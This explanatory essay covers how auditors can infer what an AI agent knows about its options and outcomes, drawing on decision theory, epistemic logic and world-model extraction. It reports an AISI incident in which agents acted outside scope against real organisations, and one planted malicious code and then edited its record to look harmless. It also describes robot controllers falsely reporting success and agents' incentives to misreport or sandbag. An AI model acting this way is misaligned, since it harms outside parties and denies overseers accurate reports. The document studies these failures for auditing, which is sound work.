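# Verifying what an AI agent knows about its own options and their outcomes

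## The problem: an agent's options, their outcomes and the observer

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue goals. It is now usually a trained model, often a language model, that acts through software tools, through a robot or inside a simulation. People who build, test or investigate agents often need to find out which actions an agent knew were open to it when it acted, and what it expected each of them to bring about. Researchers in reinforcement learning, decision theory, AI auditing and epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge) have all worked on parts of this problem, mostly without a common vocabulary.

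A small example illustrates most of the difficulties. A maintenance agent can respond to a leaking pump in three ways. Closing valve A stops the leak with probability 0.7, closing valve B never stops it, and calling an engineer stops it with probability 0.5. The example is a simplified version of one in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), in which a maintenance robot must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The robot does best by weighing how likely each option is to work.

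### Four questions about one pump

Suppose the agent closes valve B and the water keeps running. Perhaps the handle of valve A had rusted solid, so that closing it was never possible. Perhaps the handle turned freely and the agent had no idea the valve was there. Perhaps it knew about both valves and wrongly expected B to work. Or it expected B to fail and closed it anyway, because it had some odd goal or because its predictions did not steer its action. Anyone watching the pump sees the same thing in every case. To tell the cases apart, an observer (an auditor, developer, evaluator or incident investigator) has to separate four questions:

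1. Which options exist? An option is an action open to the agent in its situation, whether or not the agent is aware of it.
2. Which options is the agent aware of?
3. What does the agent predict will follow each one?
4. Do those predictions amount to knowledge?

*MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) formalizes the difference between the actions that exist and those a decision maker is aware of. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, which assumes that the decision maker knows every available action. For each state s, g_A(s) is the set of actions the decision maker could perform, and g_0(s) is the subset it is aware of at the start. It can play only actions it is currently aware of, but it can become aware of more by playing a special "explore" action. At the pump, g_A contains all three actions. If an agent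 has never heard of valve A, its g_0 contains only B and the engineer, so the best it can achieve is 0.5 instead of 0.7. If it calls the engineer, an observer can't tell from that choice whether it was unaware of valve A or knew about it and thought poorly of it.

Real agents can also be wrong about which options they have. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a misconfigured task prompt had led agents in a number of runs to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the intended scope. This mistaken belief is only part of the explanation, since in some runs the agent went outside that scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task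 as intended.

Prediction is separate from awareness. A well-informed agent at the pump predicts 0.7, 0 and 0.5 for its three options. An agent that predicts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 also has a prediction for every option, and it will always close valve B. So an observer can establish what an agent predicted without establishing that it knew anything.

### Terms

A policy is the rule that maps an agent's situation and goal to its action. Richens and colleagues write it as a function from the history so far and the current goal to the next action. In a trained model, the policy is whatever the network computes, even if nobody has written the rule down.

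A world model is the agent's set of predictions about what follows each action in each situation. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation P̂ whose error |P̂ − P| stays within some bound ε. An agent that gives valve A a 0.6 chance of stopping the leak is off by 0.1 on that entry. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists predictive dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators among its uses. Some authors also use the term for a representation of the present state alone. That usage would cause confusion here, because an agent can correctly represent that valve B is open without predicting what closing it would do.

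In most of the methods that follow, an agent's belief is the probability it assigns to something, whether or not it states that probability. Philosophers often use "belief" to mean something stronger. A self-report is a statement by the agent about its own options, abilities, predictions or states. Self-reports are evidence about the agent's beliefs, but they can differ from those beliefs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the classical definition of knowledge as justified true belief, on which someone knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The pump agent would then know that closing valve B won't stop the leak if this is true, the agent believes it, and the belief has a proper basis, such as a correct piping diagram, rather than being a lucky guess. Belief here means outright belief,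 which is closer to being sure than to being fairly confident. An agent that gives valve A a 0.7 chance of working does not believe outright that closing it will work, though it may believe outright that the chance is 0.7. Philosophers dispute the definition, chiefly because of Gettier cases, in which a justified belief is true only by luck.

How much of this an observer can settle depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definitions. With black-box access, an observer can give the system inputs and study its outputs. With white-box access, the observer also gets the weights (the numbers set by training), the activations (the intermediate values the network computes on a given input), the gradients and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access lies between the two and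 covers some internal information, such as the probabilities from which a language model samples its words. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access, which covers such things as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Incident investigators use "grey-box" in a different sense. For Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, it means having the logs, prompts and records of tool calls without the model's internals. Depending on the sense used, a grey-box investigator of the pump agent might be able to inspect some activations, or might have only a log line recording that valve B was shut. To show how access affects what investigators can learn about the same event, they invent a case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts to steer clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can correlate its logs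 and replay the parts it controls. The company that supplies the model can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. A regulator that sees only outputs has to reason from substitute models and test questions, and is much less confident in its conclusion.

### Why observers want the answer

One reason is that people want to rely on agents' plans. A plant operator who lets the agent deal with leaks needs some assurance that its figure of 0.7 for valve A has some basis. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had language models predict their own success on tasks and then decide which tasks to take on when failure carried a penalty. All the models were overconfident, so their decisions were poor even though they were approximately rational given the models' estimates. An observer who checked only whether the decisions made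 sense given those estimates would have found little wrong.

An agent can still be wrong about an outcome after it has acted. *From Language to Action* (2026) describes trials of language models as controllers for a robot and reports that every model that failed at least once sometimes believed it had succeeded when it had not. One of them, DeepSeek V3.1, believed in every trial that it had succeeded, so an operator who relied on its reports would have had no reason to check for failures.

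Responsibility after harm is another reason, and here the agent's beliefs enter the arithmetic directly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the action an agent took with each action it could have taken instead. For a bad outcome φ, chosen action a and alternative a′, they compute

δ = max(0, P(φ | a) − P(φ | a′)),

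where the probabilities are those held before acting. The degree of blame is the largest δ over the alternatives, after a discount for alternatives that would have cost more.

Suppose φ is "the leak continues" and the agent closes valve B. The correct probability of φ is 1 if the agent closes valve B, 0.3 if it closes valve A and 0.5 if it calls the engineer. Ignoring costs, the blame score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the agent was unaware of valve A and the comparison leaves that valve out, the score falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent sincerely believed that closing valve B had a 0.9 chance of working, it gave the leak only a 0.1 chance of continuing and saw no better alternative, so the score is 0.

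Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also account for cost by multiplying δ by (N − extra cost)/N, where N is a constant larger than the cost of any action. The larger N is, the less cost counts. If calling the engineer costs 2 units more than turning a valve and N is 10, the δ of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

The same act therefore scores 0.7, 0.5 or 0 depending on what the agent was aware of and what it predicted. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) gives a standard reply to the concern that this seems to excuse agents for ignorance. It points out that people sometimes judge blame by the beliefs an agent ought to have had. For example, a drunk driver may sincerely have thought it was safe to drive, but others still blame him. An investigator who judges blame this way needs a standard for what a competent agent would have believed, as well as the facts about this agent.

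When AISI published its report on the case in August 2026, it could not yet be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. Lawyers have noticed this difficulty, and Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* argues that the legal questions are shifting from whether autonomous agents can affect outside systems to how organisations will establish authority, attribution, accountability and evidence when they do.

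Developers and evaluators also want the answer before deployment. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet. Suppose an agent never takes some harmful action during testing. It may have seen the option and chosen not to take it, or it may never have noticed it. Both cases produce the same test record, but the risks differ because an agent that didn't notice the option may notice it later, or a user may point it out.

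Outside evaluators mostly have to work on this problem with little access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers decide what access third parties get, and that it is often limited to black-box queries. The results of such queries vary with the elicitation method, the procedure an evaluator uses to bring out what the agent knows or can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) attributes this to the vast space of possible inputs, which no amount of sampling can efficiently cover.

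### Two obstacles

Only the chosen action has an observable outcome. If the agent closes valve A and the leak stops, the observer learns what closing A did on that occasion, but nothing about the other options, the engineer and valve B. Even for valve A, one success is weak evidence for preferring a forecast of 0.7 to a forecast of 0.5, because the leak is only 1.4 times as likely to stop if the true chance is 0.7 as if it is 0.5.

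Observing more leaks helps check an agent's prediction for valve A, but not for valve B if the agent never uses it. Suppose two agents both predict 0.7 for valve A and 0.5 for the engineer, but one predicts 0 for valve B and the other predicts 0.6. Both close valve A every time, so after a thousand leaks their records match and don't reveal the second agent's serious mistake about valve B. The mistake will matter when valve A jams, because the first agent will call the engineer while the second will turn valve B, which does nothing.

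Researchers can avoid this problem in a simulation whose rules they know, because they can work out what every untaken action would have done. On a live system, somebody has to try the other action, and the leak may be gone by then. Rerunning the agent in the same situation is not a dependable substitute. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several reasons a rerun can differ from the original, including random sampling in the model's output, stored documents that have since changed and updates the provider makes without notice. Even a faithful rerun would only reproduce the agent's choice and wouldn't show the outcome of the action it passed over.

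The other obstacle is that the agent may have reasons to misreport. If training has rewarded it for fixing leaks by itself, it gains by giving a high number for valve A so that nobody calls the engineer. If it closes valve B and causes a flood, it benefits from saying that it had expected B to work, because its blame under the scoring above falls from 0.7 to 0 if the claim is believed. During a test before deployment, it might gain from sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below its ability.

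Some of this has already happened. In the most serious run that AISI described, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An observer relying on the visible record would then have seen the agent's edited version.

A false report doesn't prove that an agent meant to deceive. The robot controllers that announced success after failing may have been mistaken. An observer has to allow for both error and concealment, which need different remedies. Giving the agent better information may correct a mistake, but it could also help a deceptive agent hide what it knows.

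### Where the evidence comes from

An observer can draw on an agent's choices, forecasts, self-reports and internal states. Choices carry information about the agent's predictions, because an agent that reliably reaches its goals has to favour actions that work. Richens and colleagues prove a version of this for fully observed environments, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Forecasts are stated probabilities that someone can later compare with results, at least for the actions the agent takes. Self-reports cover more, including options the agent never used, which makes them harder to check. With white-box access, an observer can also examine internal states, which may contain information that the agent neither states nor acts on.

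These sources can disagree about a single decision. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a small maze drawn in text, with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures chosen as illustrations, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked. An observer would conclude from the move that the agent didn't know about the wall, but from the answer that it did. The researchers asked the question in a separate run of the model, so the answer may also have drawn on something that played no part in the move.

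## What counts as an option, and what it takes to know one has it

Before asking whether the pump agent knew its options, an observer needs a list of them, and decision theorists disagree about what belongs on it. Their standard rule for rational choice is to take the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is if it takes that option:

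EU(A) = Σ P(Oᵢ | A) U(Oᵢ),

where P is the agent's probability and U measures how good an outcome is. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, points out that this formula gives a number to any proposition at all, including the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That would be excellent news, but nobody can now choose it. The theory therefore needs a separate account of which propositions are options, and Hedden supplies one in the chapter "Options and the Subjective Ought".

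### Abilities, beliefs about abilities, and decisions

Hedden gives a counterexample to the obvious account, on which an agent's options are the acts it can in fact perform. Jane, a hiker, comes to a fast creek. She is able to ford it, and fording it would be best, but the water is up to mid-thigh and she seriously doubts that she can get across. It would be odd to call her irrational for turning back. The formula doesn't take her doubt into account, because the probability that she tries and fails to ford the creek, given that she fords it, is zero.

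The same problem arises in the pump example. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the handle of valve A will turn, a 0.7 chance that the leak will stop if it does, and a 0.5 chance that calling the engineer will stop the leak. If the option is "close valve A", its chance of success is 0.7, and calling the engineer looks irrational. If the option is "try to close valve A", its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and calling the engineer is the better choice. An observer who wrongly lists the option as "close valve A" would misread a sensible decision, perhaps concluding that the agent thought closing the valve wouldn't help much.

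Hedden argues that an agent must be able to take each of its options and must believe that it can. He also argues that two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. In his example, Jane can ford a creek, but Twin Jane, who has exactly the same beliefs and desires, would fail. If only Jane has the option of fording the creek, the theory gives different advice to two people who can't tell which of them they are. Counting only the acts an agent knows it can perform doesn't solve this, because Jane could know that she can cross while Twin Jane falsely believes that she can.

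His solution is that options are decisions. Jane can decide to ford the creek or decide to turn back, and the theory evaluates those decisions. He adopts the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an agent can make any decision it doesn't believe would be ineffective, so the decisions open to it depend only on its own beliefs.

Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies that no account can meet all of Hedden's requirements. For any agent at any moment, there could be a duplicate in the same mental state who is about to be killed by an unseen bus. Even deciding takes time, so the duplicate can't decide anything and has no options. If agents in the same mental state must have the same options, the original agent has none either, and neither does anyone else. Koon concludes that options depend partly on the world outside the agent, so an agent can be wrong about them. The argument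 also applies to software, because an operator can stop a process between steps.

Koon's own candidates for options are combinations of the smallest movements an agent consciously controls. Agents are seldom mistaken about these, though the list is enormous. Koon also reports that Hedden has since given up the belief requirement, because decision theory had no good way to handle an agent's uncertainty about its options. Under that requirement, someone who believes, without being certain, that they can walk a tightrope across a canyon might be criticized for sensibly staying put.

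One response is to count only what the agent is certain it can do. Schwarz (2020) argues in *Objects of Choice* that this leaves very little. A person can't be absolutely certain that their arm still works, or even that they have the willpower to make some decision. He borrows an example of a marksman who can voluntarily hold his rifle in thousands of slightly different ways. The marksman couldn't describe them, so it is hard to see which propositions about them he could be certain of.

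Schwarz proposes a model based on robotics. The robot's options are the commands its decision module can send, and each has a label that doesn't describe what the command does. The robot assigns probabilities to each command's possible results, such as 0.8 for moving left and 0.2 for staying in place because of a slippery floor or a glass wall. It revises these probabilities as it learns.

For an agent that acts through software tools, the tool call is the natural counterpart of a motor command. The agent then has to predict whether the handle of valve A will turn after it sends the call. This helps an observer, because logs usually record calls, and a doubt about what the agent can do becomes a testable prediction.

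It doesn't settle questions of blame, where closing valve B scored 0.7 if valve A counted as an alternative and 0.5 if it didn't. Hedden's account supports the lower figure, and an account based on ability alone supports the higher one. Koon suggests a further standard, under which an act is an option only if the agent ought to believe, given its evidence, that it can perform the act. Ignorance would then not excuse an agent that had a piping diagram and never opened it. Koon would keep this standard alongside one based on what the agent actually believes. Using both seems right for investigators too, because carelessness and bad choices call for different corrections.

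### Knowledge as truth in every compatible state

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, has a precise definition of what it is to know that an option is available. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, give it book-length treatment. One of the book's four authors restates it in a later paper, Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*. A system is a set R of runs, each of which is one complete possible history. At time t in run r, agent i has a local state rᵢ(t), which contains whatever information it can use to choose its actions. The agent can't distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both. Then

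Kᵢφ holds at (r, t) if and only if φ holds at every point (r′, t′) of R where r′ᵢ(t′) = rᵢ(t).

Agent i knows φ if φ is true in every situation compatible with its information. The actual situation is always one of these, so whatever the agent knows is true. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) spells out that the agent doesn't know φ if φ is false in even one situation it can't distinguish from the actual one.

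The definition doesn't require the agent to have reasons, or even to have considered φ. An observer ascribes the knowledge from outside. Moses illustrates this with a bed lamp's switch. In the off position, the switch "knows" that the lamp is not lit. In the on position, it knows that the lamp is lit if bulbs never fail in R, but not if R contains a run in which the bulb has burnt out.

The observer chooses R, so a careless choice can credit the agent with knowledge it lacks. Suppose the observer's model of the pump room leaves out the possibility of a stuck pressure gauge. In that model, the agent knows the pressure whenever it reads the gauge. If the observer adds a run with a stuck gauge, the agent no longer counts as knowing the pressure, although nothing about the agent has changed. There is a separate dispute about whether knowledge in the ordinary sense also needs a justification that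 isn't lucky.

Under this definition, an agent also knows everything its information implies, however hard that is to work out. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* says this makes the definition suitable only for ideal knowers. Suppose a maintenance log contains an encrypted password that could have come from only one original. The password is then the same in every situation compatible with the log, so an agent that has read the log "knows" it, even if recovering it would take centuries. The alternative is algorithmic knowledge, which depends on what a procedure available to the agent would answer. Such a procedure might wrongly answer "yes", so the paper calls it sound only if its definite answers are correct. The advantage of this version for an observer is that it concerns what the agent can work out in practice.

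### The locked cabinet

Suppose the plant keeps valve A in a cabinet with a four-digit keypad. The agent knows that exactly one of the 10,000 codes opens it, but has no information about which. Let I be the set of states compatible with the agent's information, which includes one state for each code. The following is true:

∀s ∈ I ∃c: entering code c opens the cabinet in state s.

In every compatible state, some code works. But this is false:

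∃c ∀s ∈ I: entering code c opens the cabinet in state s.

The agent knows that some code opens the cabinet but not which one, because no single code works in every state compatible with what it knows. In epistemic logic, K ∃c Opens(c) holds but ∃c K Opens(c) doesn't. If an observer asks the agent whether it knows that a code will open the cabinet, it can honestly say yes, though its chance of success on one attempt is 1 in 10,000.

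Whether the agent knows how to open the cabinet depends on what counts as an action. If the keypad allows unlimited attempts, entering every code from 0000 to 9999 in order is a single plan that works in every compatible state, so the agent knows a plan that will open the cabinet. At five seconds an attempt, the plan could take almost 14 hours, which is little use during a leak. If the keypad locks permanently after three wrong entries, no plan works in every state, and the agent has at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of opening the cabinet.

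In a similar example from Schwarz, you have two berries and know that one is a blueberry and the other is poisonous, but not which is which. You may be certain that some decision you could make would lead you to eat the blueberry, but no decision could make you certain that you were about to eat it. Schwarz concludes that "eat the blueberry" is not one of your options. By the same test, "enter the right code" is not an option for the agent at the cabinet, though "enter 4071" may be.

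The same difference arises in strategic logics, which describe what an agent can bring about whatever happens around it. With perfect information, an agent can open the cabinet if it has a strategy that opens it. With imperfect information, logicians require the strategy to be uniform, meaning that it prescribes the same action in any two states the agent can't tell apart. This rules out "enter whichever code is correct", but not "enter 4071", which opens the cabinet if 4071 happens to be the code. A stronger notion of ability excludes such lucky guesses by requiring the strategy to succeed from every state the agent can't distinguish from the actual one, which in this case means the agent knows which code works.

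The philosophical debate about knowing how is about something close to this. Intellectualists hold that to know how to open the cabinet is to know, of some way of opening it, that it is a way of opening it. Their opponents, following Gilbert Ryle, hold that knowing how is a practical ability that no amount of factual knowledge can provide. An observer who sides with Ryle can test for know-how by watching the agent perform, while one who sides with the intellectualists must also find out whether the agent represents the method. A robot that reliably frees stiff valve handles but has no representation of how it does so would pass the first test but not the second.

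How an agent describes an action to itself also matters. *The Use of Knowledge Preconditions in Language Processing* counts an agent as able to perform an act only if it knows a "recipe" for the act as well as being physically capable of it. The paper applies this requirement to descriptions of actions. "Enter the correct code" and "enter 4071" may describe the same key presses, but an agent can only carry out a description it knows how to turn into key presses. An observer who asks an agent about its options should therefore ask for them in a form the agent could execute, such as the exact tool call with its arguments.

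### Inferring knowledge from a correct action

Moses's knowledge of preconditions principle lets an observer infer from an agent's actions what it knew. It holds that if φ must be true for an agent to perform an action, then the agent must also know φ to perform it.

His example is a cash machine that pays out only to customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but today the machine can't communicate with the bank, so it doesn't pay her. The bank's rule is only about account balances, not what the machine knows. But the machine would be in the same local state with a customer whose account was empty, so if it paid Alice, it would also pay that customer and break the rule.

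The proof has the same structure. Suppose an agent performs an action at a point where it doesn't know φ. By the definition of knowledge, φ is false at some point that the agent can't distinguish from this one. If the agent's local state determines whether it acts, it also performs the action at that point, so φ is not a necessary condition for the action.

An observer who sees a correctly designed machine pay out can therefore conclude that it knew the balance was sufficient, without questioning it or opening it up. The inference requires what Moses calls a "conscious action", meaning that the agent's local state completely determines whether it performs the action. The term has nothing to do with experience. A language model that samples its words at random doesn't meet this condition unless the observer counts the random draw as part of its local state. Alternatively, the observer can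 use the variants that Moses says are possible for nondeterministic protocols.

A more serious difficulty is that the condition has to hold in every run where the agent acts. Suppose the agent enters 4071 and the cabinet opens. If the agent always enters 4071, it would do so even in runs where the code is different, so 4071 being correct isn't a necessary condition for its action and the principle doesn't apply. The success is still evidence that the agent knows the code, because a random guess would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of working. But if 4071 is the manufacturer's default, an agent that tries the default would do just as well as one that knew the code.

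Staff could separate these explanations by resetting the code at random and showing the agent the new code in only half the trials. If the agent always enters the right code when it has seen it, and never enters one when it hasn't, the principle starts to apply. No finite number of trials can establish what the agent would do in every possible run, but if the agent is a simple program, a developer who can inspect it may be able to prove this.

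The principle is also limited in what it can show about outcomes. Closing valve A stops the leak only 70% of the time, so a stopped leak can't be a necessary condition for closing it. An observer therefore can't use the principle to conclude that the agent knew the leak would stop, however well the agent chooses. At most, the observer could conclude that the agent knew facts that always hold when it acts, such as that the cabinet was open.

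### Options the agent does not represent

The agent at the cabinet knows that there is a code to find. The logic described so far doesn't work well for an agent that has never heard of valve A. In that logic, an agent that doesn't know φ always knows that it doesn't know φ, because its information is the same in all the states it can't tell apart. But an agent unaware of valve A doesn't know whether the valve is open, and doesn't know that it doesn't know. The logic also implies that this agent knows valve A is either open or not open, because this is true in every state.

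In 1988, Fagin and Halpern proposed a fix that adds a list of the things an agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows φ only if φ is true in every compatible state and is on the list. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* shows that algorithmic knowledge can be treated as a case of awareness if the procedure is sound.

Asking an agent about an option makes the agent aware of it. For example, the question "Did you consider valve A?" reveals that valve A exists. It is safer to start with an open question about what the agent could do, and to name particular options only afterwards. A tool listed in the agent's instructions may still have played no part in its deliberation, so observers need separate methods to check whether the agent considered it.

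Changing the incentives can sometimes show whether an agent knows about an option without naming it. Suppose two agents both think that calling the engineer has a 0.5 chance of success and that valve B has none. One gives valve A a 0.2 chance, and the other has never heard of it. Both call the engineer. The operator then offers three times the usual reward for any repair made without outside help. The agent that knows about valve A now expects 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times the usual reward from trying it, compared with 0.5 from calling the engineer, so it switches. The unaware agent has no reason to switch, but the offer might lead it to search for options it had missed, so a switch doesn't prove that an agent already knew about the valve.

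### Predicting one's own choice

An agent that predicts what will follow each option may also predict which option it will take. Philosophers including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent can't sensibly assign probabilities to the options it is still choosing between. One argument is about bets, a common way to measure beliefs. If someone offers the pump agent a bet that it will close valve B, the agent can win by closing it. The odds it accepts then show what it would do for the money rather than how likely it thought it was to close the valve. A related argument is that if the agent is already certain it will call the engineer, it has nothing left to decide.

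James Joyce, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek have defended the opposite view. The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure this kind of belief, not that the belief doesn't exist. Agents also need to predict their later choices in order to plan. Hedden discusses a professor who should decline an invitation to write an article because he believes he would never get around to writing it if he accepted. Supporters of the crowding-out view can accept this case, since the professor is not now deciding whether to write the article. Whichever view is right, an observer who asks a deliberating agent to forecast its choice may prompt a decision instead.

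The five-and-ten problem shows how self-prediction can distort an agent's view of its options. It comes from agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It is a program that can prove theorems about its own code. It goes through pairs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x" and "if I take the 10, I get y". It searches for a proof of each pair in turn, and acts on the first pair it proves. Suppose the first pair on its list, S, is "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The trouble arises as follows:

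1. If S has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the 5, because 5 is more than 0.
2. If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, so the statement about the 5 is true.
3. The agent then doesn't take the 10. In standard logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is also true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a suitable proof system that can prove "if S is provable, then S" can also prove S.
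6. The agent therefore finds a proof of S, provided its search is long enough, and takes the 5.

If the agent had started with the correct pair, it would have taken the 10, so the failure depends on the order of its search. But each step of the reasoning is valid. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is true as a statement of logic because the agent never takes the 10, but it is false as a claim about what would have happened if it had. An observer who checked the agent's proofs, or compared its statements with the record of what it did, would find no error.

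One remedy is to make the agent take each note at random with some small probability. It then can't prove that it won't take the 10, so step 3 fails. But the agent will sometimes take the worse option, which is harmless when it is choosing between banknotes but can do harm when it is operating valves. Actions taken at random may also have different results from the same actions taken for a reason.

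Another remedy is a rule that if the agent ever proves it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Suppose the agent found a proof of S, which says that taking the 10 yields 0. It can also prove that taking the 10 yields 10, so it could prove that it won't take the 10. The rule would then make it take the 10, contradicting the proof. So if the proof system is sound and the agent checks this rule first with a long enough search, it will never find a proof of S. But an agent with a faulty proof system might take a terrible action precisely because it had "proved" that it wouldn't.

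Most decision theorists would instead replace the logical conditional with a causal one. The agent works out what would follow if something outside it set its action to "take the 10", and ignores the code that selects the action. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) in a world model have this form, and Schwarz's labelled commands serve a similar purpose. This avoids the proof of S, but the agent still needs a source for its causal model.

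Trained agents don't usually choose by searching for proofs about their own code, so they are unlikely to fail in exactly this way. They can still make bad predictions about options they never take. If an agent learns only from the results of its own choices and never closes valve B, nothing in its experience will correct a mistaken belief that closing it stops the leak.

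## Recovering an agent's predictions from its choices

An agent that never closes valve B leaves no record of what it expects would happen if it did. An observer can still learn about that expectation by asking the agent to choose between goals whose difficulty depends on what closing the valve does. Using this idea, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain an approximate model of its environment, which a fairly simple procedure can extract.

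The paper presents its procedure as completing a set with planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model. The paper's procedure derives the world model from a policy and a goal.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) stay the same over time. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. A training rig where the leak keeps coming back fits this description, but a single leak in a working plant doesn't.

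A basic goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal consists of several basic goals to be completed in order, and an agent achieves an either-or goal by completing any one of several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal ψ of depth n or less,

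P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the best probability any policy could reach).

The failure rate δ is measured relative to the best possible policy. If the best policy would repair a machine half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 repairs it at least 48% of the time. The definition requires only competence, so the agent doesn't have to satisfy any axioms of rational preference.

The theorem then says that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with error

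|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For valve A, P is 0.7. With δ = 0.04, the bound is about 0.094 at depth 50 and 0.030 at depth 500. An observer who doesn't know P can use the worst case, P = 0.5, which gives 0.103 and 0.032.

Deeper goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 reaches only a tenth of the possible success rate, but if it does so for all goals up to depth 471, the bound for valve A is again 0.094. The bound is much less useful for rare outcomes. Suppose closing valve A bursts the pipe 1% of the time. At depth 50 and δ = 0.04, the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability of a burst, so an agent could meet the definition while treating a burst as impossible. Ruling out such errors about rare disasters would require much deeper goals.

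### Finding the point where the choice switches

To estimate the probability that valve A stops the leak, the observer offers the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to close valve A on a fixed number of separate leaks, say ten. The first goal is met if the valve works at most k times, and the second if it works more than k times. The agent can't change how often the valve works, so it can only choose the goal that is more likely to be met. Each goal has to begin with a different action, so the agent's first move shows the observer which one it chose.

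The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a low k and ask the agent to choose.
2. Record only its first move, which shows the goal it has picked.
3. Raise k by one and ask again.
4. Stop at the first k where the agent picks "at most k". Call this k*.
5. Estimate the probability as k* divided by the number of attempts, or subtract half a step from k* first, as the published algorithm does.

With a true success rate of 0.7, the chances near the switch are:

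| k | Valve works at most k times | Valve works more than k times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | at most 8 |

The agent switches at k = 7, so the estimate is 0.70, or 0.65 with the half-step correction. An agent with δ = 0.04 cannot switch at any other k. If it switched at 6, it would accept a 0.350 chance of success when 0.650 was available, a shortfall of 46%.

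Ten attempts correspond to depth 21, because each attempt takes two basic goals (get to the leak and close the valve, then see the required result) and the signal takes one more. The bound at that depth is 0.148, so the procedure does better here than the bound guarantees. For 250 attempts, the observer can find the switch in about eight questions by halving the range each time. Only the first move matters, so the test doesn't require anyone to fix a leak.

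These goals are unwieldy when written out, because "at most 7 out of 10" covers 968 different sequences of success and failure. Richens and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiment. The observer first has the agent choose between aiming for one success and aiming for one failure. An agent that gives valve A a 0.7 chance picks success. The observer then offers it a choice between ten successes in a row and k failures in a row. Ten successes have a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. Two failures are more likely, at 0.09, but three are slightly less likely, at 0.027. The agent therefore switches from failures to successes at k = 3, and solving P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5 gives an estimate of 0.72.

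*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* later proved that pairs of runs like these are enough. For an optimal agent, or a deterministic one with δ below 1/2, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. The agent also has to be competent at far fewer goals. An observer can more easily believe that an agent handles a few simple either-or goals well than that it handles every goal of depth 500.

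### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and compared the extracted probabilities with the true ones.

Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked. For each agent, the researchers found the greatest goal depth at which its average failure rate stayed at 0.04. The average error fell roughly as this depth to the power −1/2, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep had about half the error.

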